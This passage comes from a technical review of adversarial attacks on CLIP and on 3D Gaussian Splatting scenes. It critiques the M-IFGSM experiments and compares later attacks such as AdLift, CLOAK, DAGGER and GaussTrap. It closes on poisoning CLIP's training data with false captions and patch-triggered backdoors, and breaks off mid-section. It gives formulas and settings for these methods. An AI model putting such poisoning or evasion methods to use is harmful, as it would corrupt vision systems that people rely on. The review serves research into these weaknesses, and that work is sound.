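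A value reaches the full distance only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. If the signs were random from step to step, the typical distance would be about $\epsilon\sqrt{N}$. For 100 steps of one level each, that is 10 levels, compared with a maximum of 100.

In the language of PGD, the permitted set contains every possible picture with the original background. Given enough steps, the algorithm could replace the apple with anything. One more clipping operation would prevent this. With a limit $\rho$ on the total change, the untargeted update becomes

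$$X_{n+1} = X_{\text{inv}} + M\odot\operatorname{Clip}_{X,\rho}\Big\{X_n + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X_n,y_{\text{true}})\big)\Big\}$$

The missing limit matters because Zeybey and colleagues call their noise "nearly imperceptible", and readers cannot check this from the paper. It does not report $\epsilon$, $N$, or any measure of visibility, such as the largest change to any pixel or a test with human viewers. The only evidence for the claim is a handful of sample pictures.

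The group's earlier work gave more detail. Ergezer and colleagues included a clip to within $\epsilon$ of the original in their formula and reported results at eight noise levels from 0.5 to 50. With the shared perturbation, the accuracy of the classifier MobileNetV2 on the held-back views fell from 65% on clean images to 47% at the lowest level, 9% at level 15 and zero at level 30. These settings cannot fill the gap in the later paper because the classifier was different and the units are unclear. The earlier paper equates a level of 15 with 15% noise, which would be 38 brightness levels out of 255, but elsewhere uses an $\epsilon$ of 0.05.

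Recent attacks on CLIP usually have a stated limit on how much each pixel value can change. In *VoteAlign*, Wan and Yang (2026) attacked CLIP ViT-B/32 with 40 and 100 steps of PGD and changed no pixel value by more than 3 levels out of 255. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten steps and a limit of one level on CLIP ViT-B/16, the model that Zeybey and colleagues attacked. This attack reduced the model's accuracy on ImageNet from 63.9% to zero, and its average accuracy over 16 datasets from 63.6% to about 1%.

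An attack that can alter the whole image therefore does not need visible noise to fool this model. M-IFGSM may well have succeeded with small changes too, but without the settings this is only a guess.

The experiments of Nie and colleagues also suggest that an attack that follows the gradient will mostly add fine grain to the object. For ViT-B/16, about 89% of the gradient's energy lay in middle and high spatial frequencies, which correspond to fine texture rather than broad shading. An attack confined to low frequencies needed a limit of 16 levels to do the damage that high-frequency noise did with 2, and it left visible waves in the picture.

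### When the attack stops

M-IFGSM stops before the last step if the true label's probability is 0 and the loss is above 20, which is a much stricter test than whether the label is wrong. A loss of 20 corresponds to a probability of $e^{-20}$, or about two in a billion. At CLIP's scale of 100, if one wrong label dominates, the true label must trail it by 0.20 in similarity. In the apple example, "apple" begins 0.04 ahead of "peach". Changing the gap by 0.04 makes the two equal, but the attack stops early only once the change reaches 0.24.

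The extra steps may make the misclassification more stable under later changes to the image. They also add noise that was not needed to cause it, and that noise has no limit.

The first condition is odd because a softmax never produces a probability of exactly zero, though a computer can round a very small one down to zero. In 16-bit arithmetic, this happens to probabilities below about $3\times10^{-8}$, or at a loss of about 17, so the threshold of 20 determines when to stop. In 32-bit arithmetic, it would require a loss of around 100 and a similarity gap of about 1. Photographs will hardly ever reach that, so nearly every attack would run for all $N$ steps. Zeybey and colleagues do not state which precision they used, although it could change how much noise the object receives.

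### Results on the photographs

Before building any 3D models, the researchers tested the altered photographs. They used one recording of each of the eight objects from Common Objects in 3D (CO3D), a collection of everyday items filmed from many angles. The top-1 columns below give the share of images for which CLIP ranked the true label first, and the top-5 column gives the share for which it ranked the true label among the first five.

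| Object | Top-1, original | Top-1, altered | Top-5, altered | Confidence in the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 100% | 0% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Cake | 100% | 0% | 0% | 99.2% |
| Couch | 100% | 12.2% | 46.3% | 66.6% |
| Hairdryer | 85.4% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |
| Hydrant | 100% | 0% | 0% | 65.6% |
| Motorcycle | 91.7% | 0% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Mouse | 82.1% | 0% | 5.1% | 88.7% |
| Suitcase | 100% | 0% | 0% | 93.4% |
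| Average, as printed | 94.9% | 2.1% | 6.4% | 88.0% |

Top-5 accuracy on the original photographs was 99.6%. The printed average for altered images, 2.1%, is a small error; the eight rows average about 1.5%. Zeybey and colleagues give 41 images per object, but the fractions for the mouse and the motorcycle fit sets of 39 and 24. With those counts, 5 of 309 altered photographs still had the correct label ranked first. All five showed the scene with two couches, where the mask had covered only one.

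The attack clearly works on the pictures it computed the noise for. But the 309 photographs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they show only eight scenes, each from many nearby angles. The experiment also has no control with random noise of the same strength inside the same mask. This control matters here because the noise has no strength limit, and any kind of noise would hide an apple if it were strong enough. Under a strict limit, the control would usually matter little.

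The paper doesn't list the labels CLIP could choose from. The list was probably longer than the eight object names. CLIP gave "motorcycle" an average probability of only 50.5% on the clean photographs, which would be surprising if the alternatives were apples, cakes and couches. A list with similar labels such as "moped" would make an untargeted attack easier, because a small shift towards one of them would count as a success.

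### Aiming at a chosen label

The tables of Zeybey and colleagues don't name the labels that replaced the true one, so no reported results support the targeted formula. For the apple, CLIP gave wrong labels with an average confidence of 99.8%, but this doesn't show that an attacker chose those labels. Hull and colleagues therefore went beyond what the paper measured when they described the attack as both targeted and untargeted.

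Newer work has the same gap. Nie and colleagues ran targeted attacks on CLIP ViT-B/16 with a limit of 4 levels, and accuracy fell from 63.9% to zero. That drop again counts only lost true labels, so an attack that aimed at "ball" and produced "peach" would count as a success.

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, measured the two goals separately. They attacked the image encoders of four open models that describe pictures in words. For the targeted attack they paired each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with another photograph at random, then altered the first until its encoder output approached that of the second:

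$$\min_{X^{\text{adv}}}\;\big\|v(X^{\text{adv}}) - v(X_{\text{target}})\big\|^2 \quad\text{with}\quad |X^{\text{adv}}_i - X_i| \le \epsilon$$

Here $v$ is the image encoder. The untargeted attack pushed the output away from that of the original photograph. After 50 steps, each model described the altered picture in one sentence. A separate language model then judged whether that sentence matched the target's description or, for the untargeted attack, differed from the original's. The limits are fractions of the full brightness range, so 0.05 is about 13 levels out of 255 and 0.20 is 51.

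| Model | Targeted, limit 0.05 | Targeted, limit 0.20 | Untargeted, limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

An attacker can make a model give a chosen description, but far less reliably than a merely wrong one. On Phi-3.5-Vision, the untargeted attack succeeded more than 45 times as often as the targeted one. An untargeted score close to 100%, like the one for M-IFGSM, is therefore weak evidence of how often the same method would produce a chosen label.

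The targets were unusually hard, since random pairing can require an image of a dog in a meadow to pass for one of a bedside lamp. A CLIP classifier with a short list of labels is easier to fool because the target only has to score higher than the other labels on the list, and the full description doesn't have to fit. Hu and colleagues compared their X with a gradient-based attack, which usually produced the intended label even though it changed very few pixels.

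Zini and colleagues' method may also understate what a targeted attack can do. They describe it as an iterated gradient-sign attack, but their pseudocode changes each pixel in proportion to the gradient itself. Where the gradient is small, the steps may be too small to ever reach the limit on pixel changes. This could explain why quadrupling that limit barely helped on three of the four models.

Scores based on a judging model also vary somewhat with the choice of judge. Kwak and colleagues rescored the captions from several targeted attacks with two different judges. M-Attack, one of the older attacks, had a success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash of 19% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and 25% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The ranking of the attacks hardly changed between judges, and the group's own SAGA came first in every case.

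Targeted attacks are much harder than untargeted ones partly because they have to move the image in one particular direction, while an untargeted attack can move it in almost any direction away from the true label. SAGA succeeded more often than M-Attack even though it moved the images slightly less far in the vector space of CLIP ViT-L/14. Across SAGA's images, the distance moved correlated only weakly (0.12) with how well the caption matched the target.

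Hull and colleagues came closest to a masked attack with a confirmed target when they applied PGD to a finished 3D scene. Their DAGGER attack blocked the gradients for every Gaussian outside the chosen object, which restricted the changes to that object as the mask does in a photograph. After 11 steps, the object detector Faster R-CNN labelled a car as a person with over 70% confidence. They reported a limit of 5.0 on the total change, measured as straight-line distance across the colour coefficients, and a step size of twice that limit divided by the number of steps. But they demonstrated the attack on only a few examples, against an object detector rather than a CLIP-style classifier, and gave no success rate over many scenes.

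### Newer and larger encoders

Zeybey and colleagues note that M-IFGSM can use the gradients of any differentiable classifier. Nie and colleagues attacked the larger CLIP ViT-L/14 with ten PGD steps, changing each pixel value by at most one level. The model's average accuracy on general object datasets fell from 83.7% to 4.0%, so its extra size offered little protection.

*When Surfaces Lie* (2026) tests a wider range of encoders with a different kind of change to the image. Its untargeted attack bends the picture as if the surface were wrinkled. A genetic algorithm tunes the wrinkles separately for each model by trying many variants and keeping the most damaging. Zero-shot accuracy fell by 54 percentage points on OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, 51 on OpenAI's ViT-L/14, 40 on MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 and 32 on the much larger EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14.

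Attacks can also work on models whose weights the attacker cannot see. M-Attack and FOA-Attack, two older methods that Kwak and colleagues compared with SAGA, made GPT-5 mini give the attacker's chosen description for 19% to 26% of images and Grok 4 Fast for 27% to 35%, depending on the attack and the judge. Like the attacks on open encoders, these could alter the whole image, and none of them had to remain effective after 3D reconstruction.

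## What survives when perturbed images train a 3D model

Noise that fools CLIP on a photograph can fail when the photograph is used to reconstruct a 3D scene, because CLIP classifies only renders of the scene and 3D Gaussian Splatting (3DGS) may not reproduce the noise.

### How 3DGS fits a scene to photographs

Kerbl and colleagues begin with the sparse cloud of points that comes from working out the camera positions. Each point becomes a round blob whose radius is the average distance to its three nearest neighbours. A blob has 59 adjustable numbers: 3 for its position, 3 for its size along each axis, 4 for its rotation, 1 for its opacity and 48 for its colour.

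The sizes and the rotation give the blob its shape. If $\mu$ is the centre, the blob's density at a point $x$ is

$$G(x) = e^{-\frac12 (x-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}, \qquad \Sigma = RSS^TR^T$$

where $S$ is a matrix with the three sizes on its diagonal and $R$ is the rotation. Training can stretch a blob into a flat disc that covers part of a wall or shrink it to a speck that holds one detail of a texture.

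Most of the 48 colour numbers let the blob's colour change with the viewing direction $d$, as a reflection does. For each of the three colour channels,

$$c(d) = \sum_{l=0}^{3}\sum_{m=-l}^{l} k_{lm}\,Y_{lm}(d)$$

The functions $Y_{lm}$ are spherical harmonics, a fixed set of smooth patterns on a sphere, and the 16 coefficients $k_{lm}$ are learned. The term with $l=0$ is the base colour, which is the same from every direction. Terms with higher $l$ vary faster as the camera moves.

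To render a pixel, the program sorts the blobs that cover it from front to back and blends their colours:

$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the blob's opacity multiplied by its density at that pixel. If the front blob has $\alpha = 0.6$ and the next has $\alpha = 0.5$, the front blob supplies 60% of the colour, the next supplies 20%, and everything behind them shares the remaining 20%.

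Each training step renders the scene from the position of one photograph and compares the two pictures with the loss

$$\ell = 0.8\,\ell_1 + 0.2\,\ell_{\text{D-SSIM}}$$

The first term of the loss is the average absolute difference between pixel values. The second measures how much local patterns of brightness and contrast differ. Gradient descent then adjusts the blobs to reduce the loss.

Every 100 steps, the program also changes the number of blobs. It looks for blobs that the gradient is pushing hard across the picture, a sign that the scene lacks detail there. It clones the small ones and splits each large one into two, dividing their size by 1.6. It deletes blobs that have become almost transparent. Every 3,000 steps, the program sets all opacities close to zero, and only the blobs that help match the photographs regain opacity.

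Training proceeds from coarse to fine. The program shrinks the photographs by a factor of four for the first 250 steps, then by a factor of two until step 500. It fits only the base colours for the first 1,000 steps, then adds one of the higher bands every 1,000 steps.

### Where pixel noise can go

Shrinking a 224×224 photograph by a factor of four leaves 56×56 pixels, each representing 16 of the originals. Fine-grained noise largely cancels out at this size, so it barely affects the first rough version of the scene. It starts to matter at full resolution, where it appears as a difference between the photograph and the render.

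If many photographs contain the same colour change at the same spot on an object, a small blob on the surface can store it in its base colour, which makes the change visible from every angle. If the change differs from one photograph to the next, the higher colour bands can store some of it. Training may also place a blob right in front of one camera, where few other cameras can see it. Kerbl and colleagues call such blobs floaters and reset the opacities partly to control them. Training blends whatever the scene cannot store in these ways across the photographs, which weakens it.

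We can roughly estimate how much of the noise the colour bands could hold. If $m$ cameras can see a spot on the object and each photograph shifts the spot's colour by an independent random amount, a least-squares fit with $p$ free coefficients keeps, on average, $p/m$ of the noise's energy (its mean square). If 18 of the 35 cameras see the spot, a single base colour keeps $1/18$ of the energy, or about 24% of the amplitude.

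If those cameras circle the object at a constant height, the 16 spherical harmonics reduce to seven independent functions of the angle. The full colour model then keeps $7/18$ of the energy, or about 62% of the amplitude. Real training mostly minimises absolute differences and covers each spot with several blobs, so these numbers are only a guide. They suggest that much of the noise can persist at the photographed angles even when it differs in every photograph.

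Ordinary scenes make only modest use of this capacity. When Kerbl and colleagues removed view-dependent colour, the average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) on three scenes fell from 26.05 to 25.35 decibels, which corresponds to 17% more squared error. PSNR measures how well a render matches a photograph, and higher values mean a closer match. It equals $10\log_{10}(255^2/\text{MSE})$ decibels, where MSE is the mean squared difference in brightness levels.

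### How CLIP labelled the renders

Zeybey and colleagues trained two 3D models of each object, one on the original photographs and one on photographs altered with M-IFGSM. They used 35 photographs per object for training and held back about six camera positions for testing.

Reconstruction alone did little harm to CLIP's accuracy. On renders of the 3D models trained on clean photographs, CLIP ranked the true label first in 95.4% of training views and 91.2% of held-out views. For the models trained on altered photographs, these figures fell to 12.5% and 35.4%, though the true label was still among CLIP's top five in 80% of the held-out views.

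The table orders the objects by CLIP's confidence in the true label on clean held-out renders. The other columns describe the models trained on altered photographs. Judging by the printed fractions, the mouse had five held-out views and the motorcycle had three.

| Object | Confidence, clean | Top-1, training views | Top-1, held-out views | Top-5, held-out views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrant | 97.5% | 8.5% | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
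| Couch | 83.6% | 80.0% | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Cake | 77.7% | 11.4% | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Apple | 74.6% | 0% | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Hairdryer | 73.9% | 0% | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Suitcase | 67.0% | 0% | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Mouse | 62.8% | 0% | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Motorcycle | 48.6% | 0% | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Average | 73.2% | 12.5% | 35.4% | 80.0% |

The couch, where the mask covered only one of two couches, accounts for 10 of the 12.5 percentage points in the training-view average. Without it, the averages are about 2.8% at training views and 28.5% at held-out views. The couch also shows how a weak attack can largely disappear during reconstruction. CLIP mislabelled 88% of the altered couch photographs but only 20% of the renders from training positions.

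For the other seven objects, top-1 accuracy makes the attack look almost undamaged at the training views, since it was zero on the altered photographs and 2.8% on the renders. Other measures show that the noise had already weakened. Across all eight objects, the true label was among the top five for 6.4% of the altered photographs, 35.1% of the training-view renders and 80.0% of the held-out renders. For the apple, the three figures were 0%, 48.5% and 100%. CLIP's average confidence in its wrong answers fell from 88.0% on the photographs to 64.8% at training views and 45.7% at held-out views. (The paper's text gives a confidence of 12% for the training views, but that number is the accuracy.)

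The hydrant had the largest gap between training and held-out views, while the suitcase never received its true label in either. Zeybey and colleagues do not explain why the objects differ. The more confident CLIP was about a clean object, the more often the true label came back at new angles, except for the motorcycle, which had three views. This would be expected if the weakened noise still pushed every object away from its label, but no longer far enough to change the result for the objects CLIP recognized most easily. Eight objects are too few to confirm this explanation.

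### What six views can show

Across all held-out renders, CLIP correctly labeled 41 of 44 from the clean models and 16 of 44 from the altered ones. A drop that large is very unlikely to be chance, so some of the attack's effect persists at new angles.

The scores for single objects are much less certain. When an object has six renders, each one changes the score by 17 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 36% to almost 100% if five of the six labels are correct, and from 0% to 46% if none are. Even these intervals treat the views as independent, although they show the same scene in the same reconstruction.

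The held-out cameras were probably close to the training cameras. Setting aside every eighth photograph, as Kerbl and colleagues did in their tests, yields exactly six from 41, five from 39 and three from 24. With this split, almost every held-out view lies between two training views. If a recording of 41 photographs circled the object once, a held-out view was about 9 degrees from the training view on either side, and the attack lost much of its effect over a very small change in angle. The experiment gives no information about cameras placed higher, lower or much further away.

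Zeybey and colleagues altered every training photograph without testing a mix of altered and clean ones, so it is unknown how many an attacker would need to alter. Clean photographs of the same surface would pull its colours back towards their true values, which could protect a scene assembled from several people's photographs.

There is no random-noise control here either, so nobody can tell how much of the damage at new angles comes from the specific noise M-IFGSM generates and how much from the surface being degraded in general.

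### Why the noise weakens at new angles

Zeybey and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to a "lack of adaptation for unseen camera positions". This arises because M-IFGSM computes the noise for each photograph separately, and the gradient at a pixel depends on the whole picture, including the background and the pixel's place in CLIP's grid of patches. The noise can therefore brighten a spot on an apple in one photograph and darken the same spot in the next.

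A 3D model has to fit a single apple to both photographs. It can partly match each one by letting colour vary with viewing angle, but between the two angles the colour is a smooth blend of values fitted to other pictures. A render from there still contains noise, but that noise wasn't computed to mislead CLIP from that position, so it behaves more like random noise, which has much less effect.

*AdLift* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation in a different setting. It aims to protect 3D scenes from unauthorised changes by InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits images according to written instructions. The perturbation is the attack in this case, since it is meant to make the editing fail. One baseline, Fit2D, has the same structure as the experiment of Zeybey and colleagues. It computes noise for each view separately, then trains a 3DGS model on the altered views. Huang and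 colleagues found that the model could not fully reproduce the noise even at the training views, because the noise conflicted between views, and that it did worse at new ones.

They scored the edited pictures with an image similarity computed by CLIP, on which lower values mean stronger disruption. CLIP served only as a measuring tool here. The table gives averages over four scenes for noise that pushes the editor's internal representation away from the original:

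| Perturbation | Training views | New views |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.889 | 0.882 |
| Random noise | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| Separate noise for each view (Fit2D) | 0.837 | 0.849 |
| Noise optimised in 3D (AdLift) | 0.814 | 0.818 |

Random noise, which degraded the pictures by a similar amount, already had some effect. Fit2D's score was 0.032 lower than random noise's at the training views but only 0.015 lower at new views, so it lost about half of its advantage. AdLift's advantage fell by only about a sixth, from 0.055 to 0.046.

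The loss of effectiveness at new views varied widely between scenes, as it did between objects in the work of Zeybey and colleagues. Fit2D worked as well at new views as at training views in one portrait scene, but did worse than random noise at new views in another. The size of the gap therefore cannot be used to predict the gap for CLIP classification. The mechanism still applies there because the conflict arises while 3DGS fits the photographs, before any editor or classifier processes a render.

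### Computing one perturbation in 3D

AdLift avoids the conflict by storing the perturbation in the scene from the start. Huang and colleagues copy all the Gaussians of a clean scene $\mathcal{G}_0$, freeze the originals and let only the copies change. They then pick a training view $v$ at random and render the current scene $\mathcal{G}$ from it to get a picture $x$. Several PGD steps alter this picture:

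$$x \leftarrow \Pi_{\eta}\Big[x - a\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(x)\big)\Big]$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the perturbation disrupts the editor, $a$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi_\eta$ keeps every pixel value within $\eta$ of the clean render $R(\mathcal{G}_0, v)$. The altered picture then becomes a target for the scene:

$$\mathcal{G} \leftarrow \mathcal{G} - b\,\nabla_{\mathcal{G}}\,\ell\big(R(\mathcal{G},v),\,x\big)$$

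After a few of these fitting steps, with learning rate $b$, the procedure repeats from another view. The new render includes what the scene has absorbed from earlier views, except noise that cannot be seen from the new angle, so the next round of PGD builds on changes that the two views can share. Huang and colleagues show magnified noise in which features such as hair and the outline of a face keep the same pattern as the camera moves.

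The limit $\eta$ strictly applies to the target picture, which the fitted scene only approximates. AdLift's advantage also depends on the measure. On a second score, which measures how well the edited picture follows the instruction (lower is better), AdLift was barely better than Fit2D, scoring 0.1787 against 0.1797 at training views and 0.1799 against 0.1825 at new ones.

An attacker could replace the editing loss with CLIP's classification loss, but this requires access to the 3D scene, not just its photographs. Someone who can supply only photographs might first build a scene, optimise the perturbation in it and publish renders as if they were photographs. The noise would then be consistent across views. Huang and colleagues tried neither variation.

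Before M-IFGSM appeared, *NeRFail* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had tied noise to 3D positions. It attacked neural radiance fields (NeRFs), an older method that stores a scene in a neural network. *NeRFail* maps pixels to points in 3D, so an attack on some views also changes how the object looks from others. The perturbations misled an image classifier at both known and unknown views. When Jiang and colleagues trained a second NeRF on the altered pictures, the perturbation carried over to it.

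The shared noise of Ergezer and colleagues also worked on held-out views, but it is fixed to the image frame, so it shifts across the object's surface as the camera moves. A 3D model trained on such images would still receive conflicting colours for the same point from different views.

### Attacks that plant visible content

Later attacks on 3DGS mostly change how the scene looks from chosen angles instead of adding faint noise. CLOAK, which Hull and colleagues introduced in June 2025 together with DAGGER, changes an object's texture in the training pictures taken from certain directions. The attacker must control those pictures but does not need access to the model that will later analyse the renders.

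Hull and colleagues rendered a car from 210 angles. The car looked normal in 110 pictures, had a road texture in 80 taken from above, and had a stop-sign texture in 20 taken from directly behind. After training a scene on all 210, they ran YOLOv8, an object detector, which locates and names objects in a picture. It found the car in 80 of the 110 normal views and missed it in 78 of the 80 overhead views.

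The road texture survived reconstruction because it appeared consistently across 80 neighbouring pictures, whereas the noise from M-IFGSM differed in every photograph. But the experiment had no matching test of an unaltered car from above, which is a hard view for this detector, so some of the 78 misses might have happened without any attack. In the group's later ComplicitSplat experiments, YOLOv8 had an average precision of only 0.31, on a scale from 0 to 1, on the clean car in the overhead scenario.

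DAGGER edits a finished scene and requires the scene file and the detector's weights. It passes gradients from the detector through the renderer to the Gaussians and edits them directly, so the attack doesn't have to survive a later reconstruction. Hull and colleagues made the detector label a car as a person and as an elephant, and a stop sign as a television.

ComplicitSplat, which appeared in 2025 and which the group revised in 2026, also begins with a released scene file, but needs neither the original photographs nor the detector. Hull and colleagues render the scene, have an image generator edit about 25 of the renders for each range of angles they want to attack, and fine-tune the scene on the results. The objective is

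$$\min_{\theta}\; a\sum_{c\in \text{attacked}} \ell\big(R(\theta,c),\,\tilde{x}_c\big) \;+\; b\sum_{c\in \text{other}} \ell\big(R(\theta,c),\,R(\theta_0,c)\big)$$

where $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are the original and altered scene, $c$ is a camera position and $\tilde{x}_c$ is an edited render. The weight $a$ lies between 10 and 25, and $b$ is 1. The second sum holds the scene to its original appearance from all other angles. It is needed because spherical harmonics change smoothly with direction, so a colour fitted at the attacked angles spills over into neighbouring ones.

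Fine-tuning preserved these edits almost completely at the edited views. Before fine-tuning, the edited pictures fooled all six detectors every time, on 23 to 30 views per detector. Afterwards, renders from the same positions still fooled four versions of YOLO every time, Faster R-CNN 96.7% of the time and DETR 92.9% of the time. Over a much larger set of test views, with results pooled across all detectors, the attack succeeded 65.4% of the time when it disguised the car as grass and 50.7% when it used a road texture. For a stop sign, the figures were 58.6% with a clock face and 40.3% with a football. Success rates for single detectors ranged from 11% to 100%.

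When Hull and colleagues removed view-dependent colour and allowed each blob only a base colour, YOLOv8's average precision on the car disguised as grass was 0.03, compared with 0.02 for the usual colour model. A single colour per blob can still fool a detector from above, but it makes the disguise harder to conceal from other directions.

*StealthAttack* (Ke, Xie and colleagues, 2025) puts a false object into one view and leaves the others nearly unchanged. Ke and colleagues first tried the simplest approach, adding the object to a single training picture and running ordinary 3DGS, but the object vanished. In the region where it should have appeared, the match with the intended picture was 13.22 decibels, against 13.21 with no attack. *IPA-NeRF* (2024) plants such illusions in NeRFs through small changes to the training pictures. Ke and colleagues adapted its method to 3DGS, but it did no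 better, reaching 13.23 decibels.

That failed attempt is the closest of these experiments to a test of partial poisoning. One altered picture among many clean ones had no measurable effect on the region, whereas Zeybey and colleagues altered all the training photographs, leaving no clean ones to offset the noise. The comparison is loose because a whole object is a much larger change than fine noise, and the cases between one altered picture and all of them remain untested.

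Ke and colleagues then added the false object to the starting cloud of points. For each of the object's pixels, they follow the line of sight from the camera and place a point where the scene is emptiest:

$$x_{\min} = \arg\min_{x = C + t d} f(x), \qquad t_{\min} \le t \le t_{\max}$$

Here $C$ is the camera's position, $d$ the direction through the pixel, and $f$ a smoothed estimate of how densely the blobs fill the space around $x$. The search ends at the surface that the camera would normally see, so nothing blocks the false object. Other cameras tend to miss such places or have something in the way. This placement raised the match to 26.01 decibels, equivalent to an error of about 13 brightness levels instead of 56, and the attack met the researchers' success criteria in six of seven scenes.

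The full method also adds strong random noise to the other training pictures and reduces it to zero as training proceeds, which makes those pictures less able to erase the object. It reached 27.04 decibels and succeeded in all seven scenes, while the match at the other views fell from 29.45 to 27.76. Ke and colleagues also tested views of increasing difficulty on a separate collection of scenes. There, the match dropped from 29.94 decibels at positions that few other cameras covered to 17.53 at the most heavily covered ones.

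An attacker who only publishes photographs could not carry out this attack. The starting points normally come from the victim's own software, although someone could distribute them with the photographs. The fading noise requires control of the training program.

In *GaussTrap* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker trains the entire 3D model and publishes it for others to download. The attacker repeats a cycle of 25 training steps on the false picture for the attacked viewpoint, 5 on nearby views and 5 on the normal photographs. The attacker renders the nearby views from a clean model, with the camera turned by up to 15 degrees. Without the nearby views, dark clouds appeared in the scene around the attacked viewpoint.

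On real scenes, the render at the attacked viewpoint matched the planted picture, such as a speed-limit sign, pedestrian or vehicle, with a PSNR of 37.74 decibels. On eight synthetic objects with a picture of the Earth planted in them, ordinary test views reached 27.98 decibels, while Kerbl and colleagues reported 33.32 for clean 3DGS on the same objects. The set-ups differ, but a gap this large suggests that the attack may visibly damage the rest of the scene.

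| Attack | What the attacker changes | Access needed | Models tested on the renders |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-IFGSM | Pixels of the object in every training photograph | Training photographs and CLIP's weights | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
| CLOAK | Texture of the object in pictures from chosen angles | Training pictures | YOLOv8 |
| DAGGER | Colours of the Gaussians in a finished scene | Scene file and the detector's weights | Faster R-CNN |
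| ComplicitSplat | A finished scene, by fine-tuning on edited renders | Scene file | Six object detectors |
| StealthAttack | One or more training pictures, the starting points and the noise during training | Training pictures, starting points and training program | None |
| GaussTrap | The scene, throughout the attacker's own training | Full control of training | None |

StealthAttack and GaussTrap measured only how closely renders matched the intended pictures. A planted speed-limit sign that is clear to a person would probably affect a classifier too, but neither group tested this. Hull and colleagues also describe MPAM-3DGS, which changes the position, shape, colour and opacity of the Gaussians to mislead the detector YOLOv5 and the image classifier ResNet-101. These changes often leave jagged edges in the renders. None of these later attacks targeted a CLIP-style model.

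## Poisoning CLIP's own training data with whole images

The simplest attacks that change CLIP itself by poisoning its training data use whole images. The attacker gives an unaltered picture a false caption, swaps one picture for another, or adds faint noise to every pixel.

These attacks differ in how much the attacker must control and how much goes wrong afterwards:

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What goes wrong at test time |
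|---|---|---|
| False captions for one picture | A few image-caption pairs | That picture |
| Replaced pictures on expired web domains | About 1,000 pictures, but not their captions | One chosen picture |
| Captions of one class on pictures of another | One or two pairs in a thousand | Searches for that class |
| Faint noise on every picture | Nearly all the training pictures, and in one version the captions | Everything the model should have learned from them |

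### One picture with many false captions

Carlini and Terzis start with a picture $x'$ and a wrong label. They collect a set $C$ of captions that mention the label and add the pairs

$$\mathcal{P} = \{(x', c) : c \in C\}$$

to the training data. To find captions, they searched the training set for the label itself. Some results were misleading, such as a caption about a basketball hoop on the side of a house, but most fitted well enough for the attack to work. They also tried CLIP's own 80 prompt templates as captions. Dataset builders often remove exact duplicates, so the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy of the picture or change a few words in each caption.

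Suppose the picture is the apple photograph, the wrong label is "basketball", and the attacker adds three pairs to a dataset of 3 million. Carlini and Terzis trained with batches of 1,024, so one pass through the data takes about 2,930 batches. One of these batches contains a poisoned pair, captioned "a kid playing with a basketball", and 1,023 clean pairs, one of which is captioned "a bowl of apples". For illustration, suppose the apple photograph has a similarity of 0.26 with the caption "a bowl of apples" and 0.10 with each of the other 1,023 captions, including the false one.

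At a scale of 100, the model gives "a bowl of apples" a probability of 99.99% and the false caption about one in nine million. The left-hand half of the contrastive loss then moves the photograph's vector $u$ in the direction

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} \;\propto\; s\Big(v_{\text{false}} - \sum_j p_j v_j\Big) \;\approx\; s\,\big(v_{\text{false}} - v_{\text{bowl}}\big)$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of caption $j$. The update pulls the photograph towards the basketball caption and pushes it equally hard away from the apples. If the batch had no caption about apples and all 1,024 similarities were equal, the pull would still have 99.9% of its full strength, and the push would spread thinly over the other captions.

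The right-hand half of the loss moves the caption's vector towards the apple photograph. The text encoder could therefore absorb the false pair by moving only that caption's vector. The photograph's vector would then stay where it was, and CLIP would still label the photograph "apple". To prevent this, Carlini and Terzis use varied captions, arguing that moving one picture is simpler for the model than moving many different sentences. Correctly matched pairs about basketball also help keep the captions' vectors in place, while the attacker's photograph need not appear in any correctly matched pair. Because the captions share the basketball but differ in their details, together they pull the photograph's vector mostly towards basketball.

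Over 30 passes through the training data, the three poisoned pairs appear in about 90 of roughly 88,000 updates. The attack relies on CLIP memorising these pairs, and it targets the same image that was used in training. The labels CLIP assigns to other photographs of apples should not change.

Carlini and Terzis tested the attack in 2021 by training CLIP models on the 3 million pairs in Conceptual Captions and on 15 million pairs from YFCC, a collection of captioned web images. For each trial, they chose a random picture and a random target from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then added between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs. The model gave the picture the target label 40% of the time with three poisoned pairs among 3 million, and about 20% of the time with 15 among 15 million. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not fall significantly.

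Both figures correspond to one poisoned pair per million. Carlini and Terzis conclude that the larger dataset isn't much harder to poison, but the success rate halved even with five times as many poisoned pairs. Chance may explain part of the gap. If each figure comes from 32 models, 40% is about 13 successes and 20% is about six.

Replacing the zero-shot classifier doesn't remove the vulnerability. Carlini and Terzis discarded the text encoder and trained a simple classifier on the image vectors of 50,000 ImageNet pictures. This classifier was vulnerable whenever the zero-shot one was, because the poisoning had moved the targeted picture's vector, which both classifiers used. They also planted backdoors triggered by a small patch, which took about a hundred times as much poisoned data as targeting a single picture.

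### Getting poisoned pictures into a web dataset

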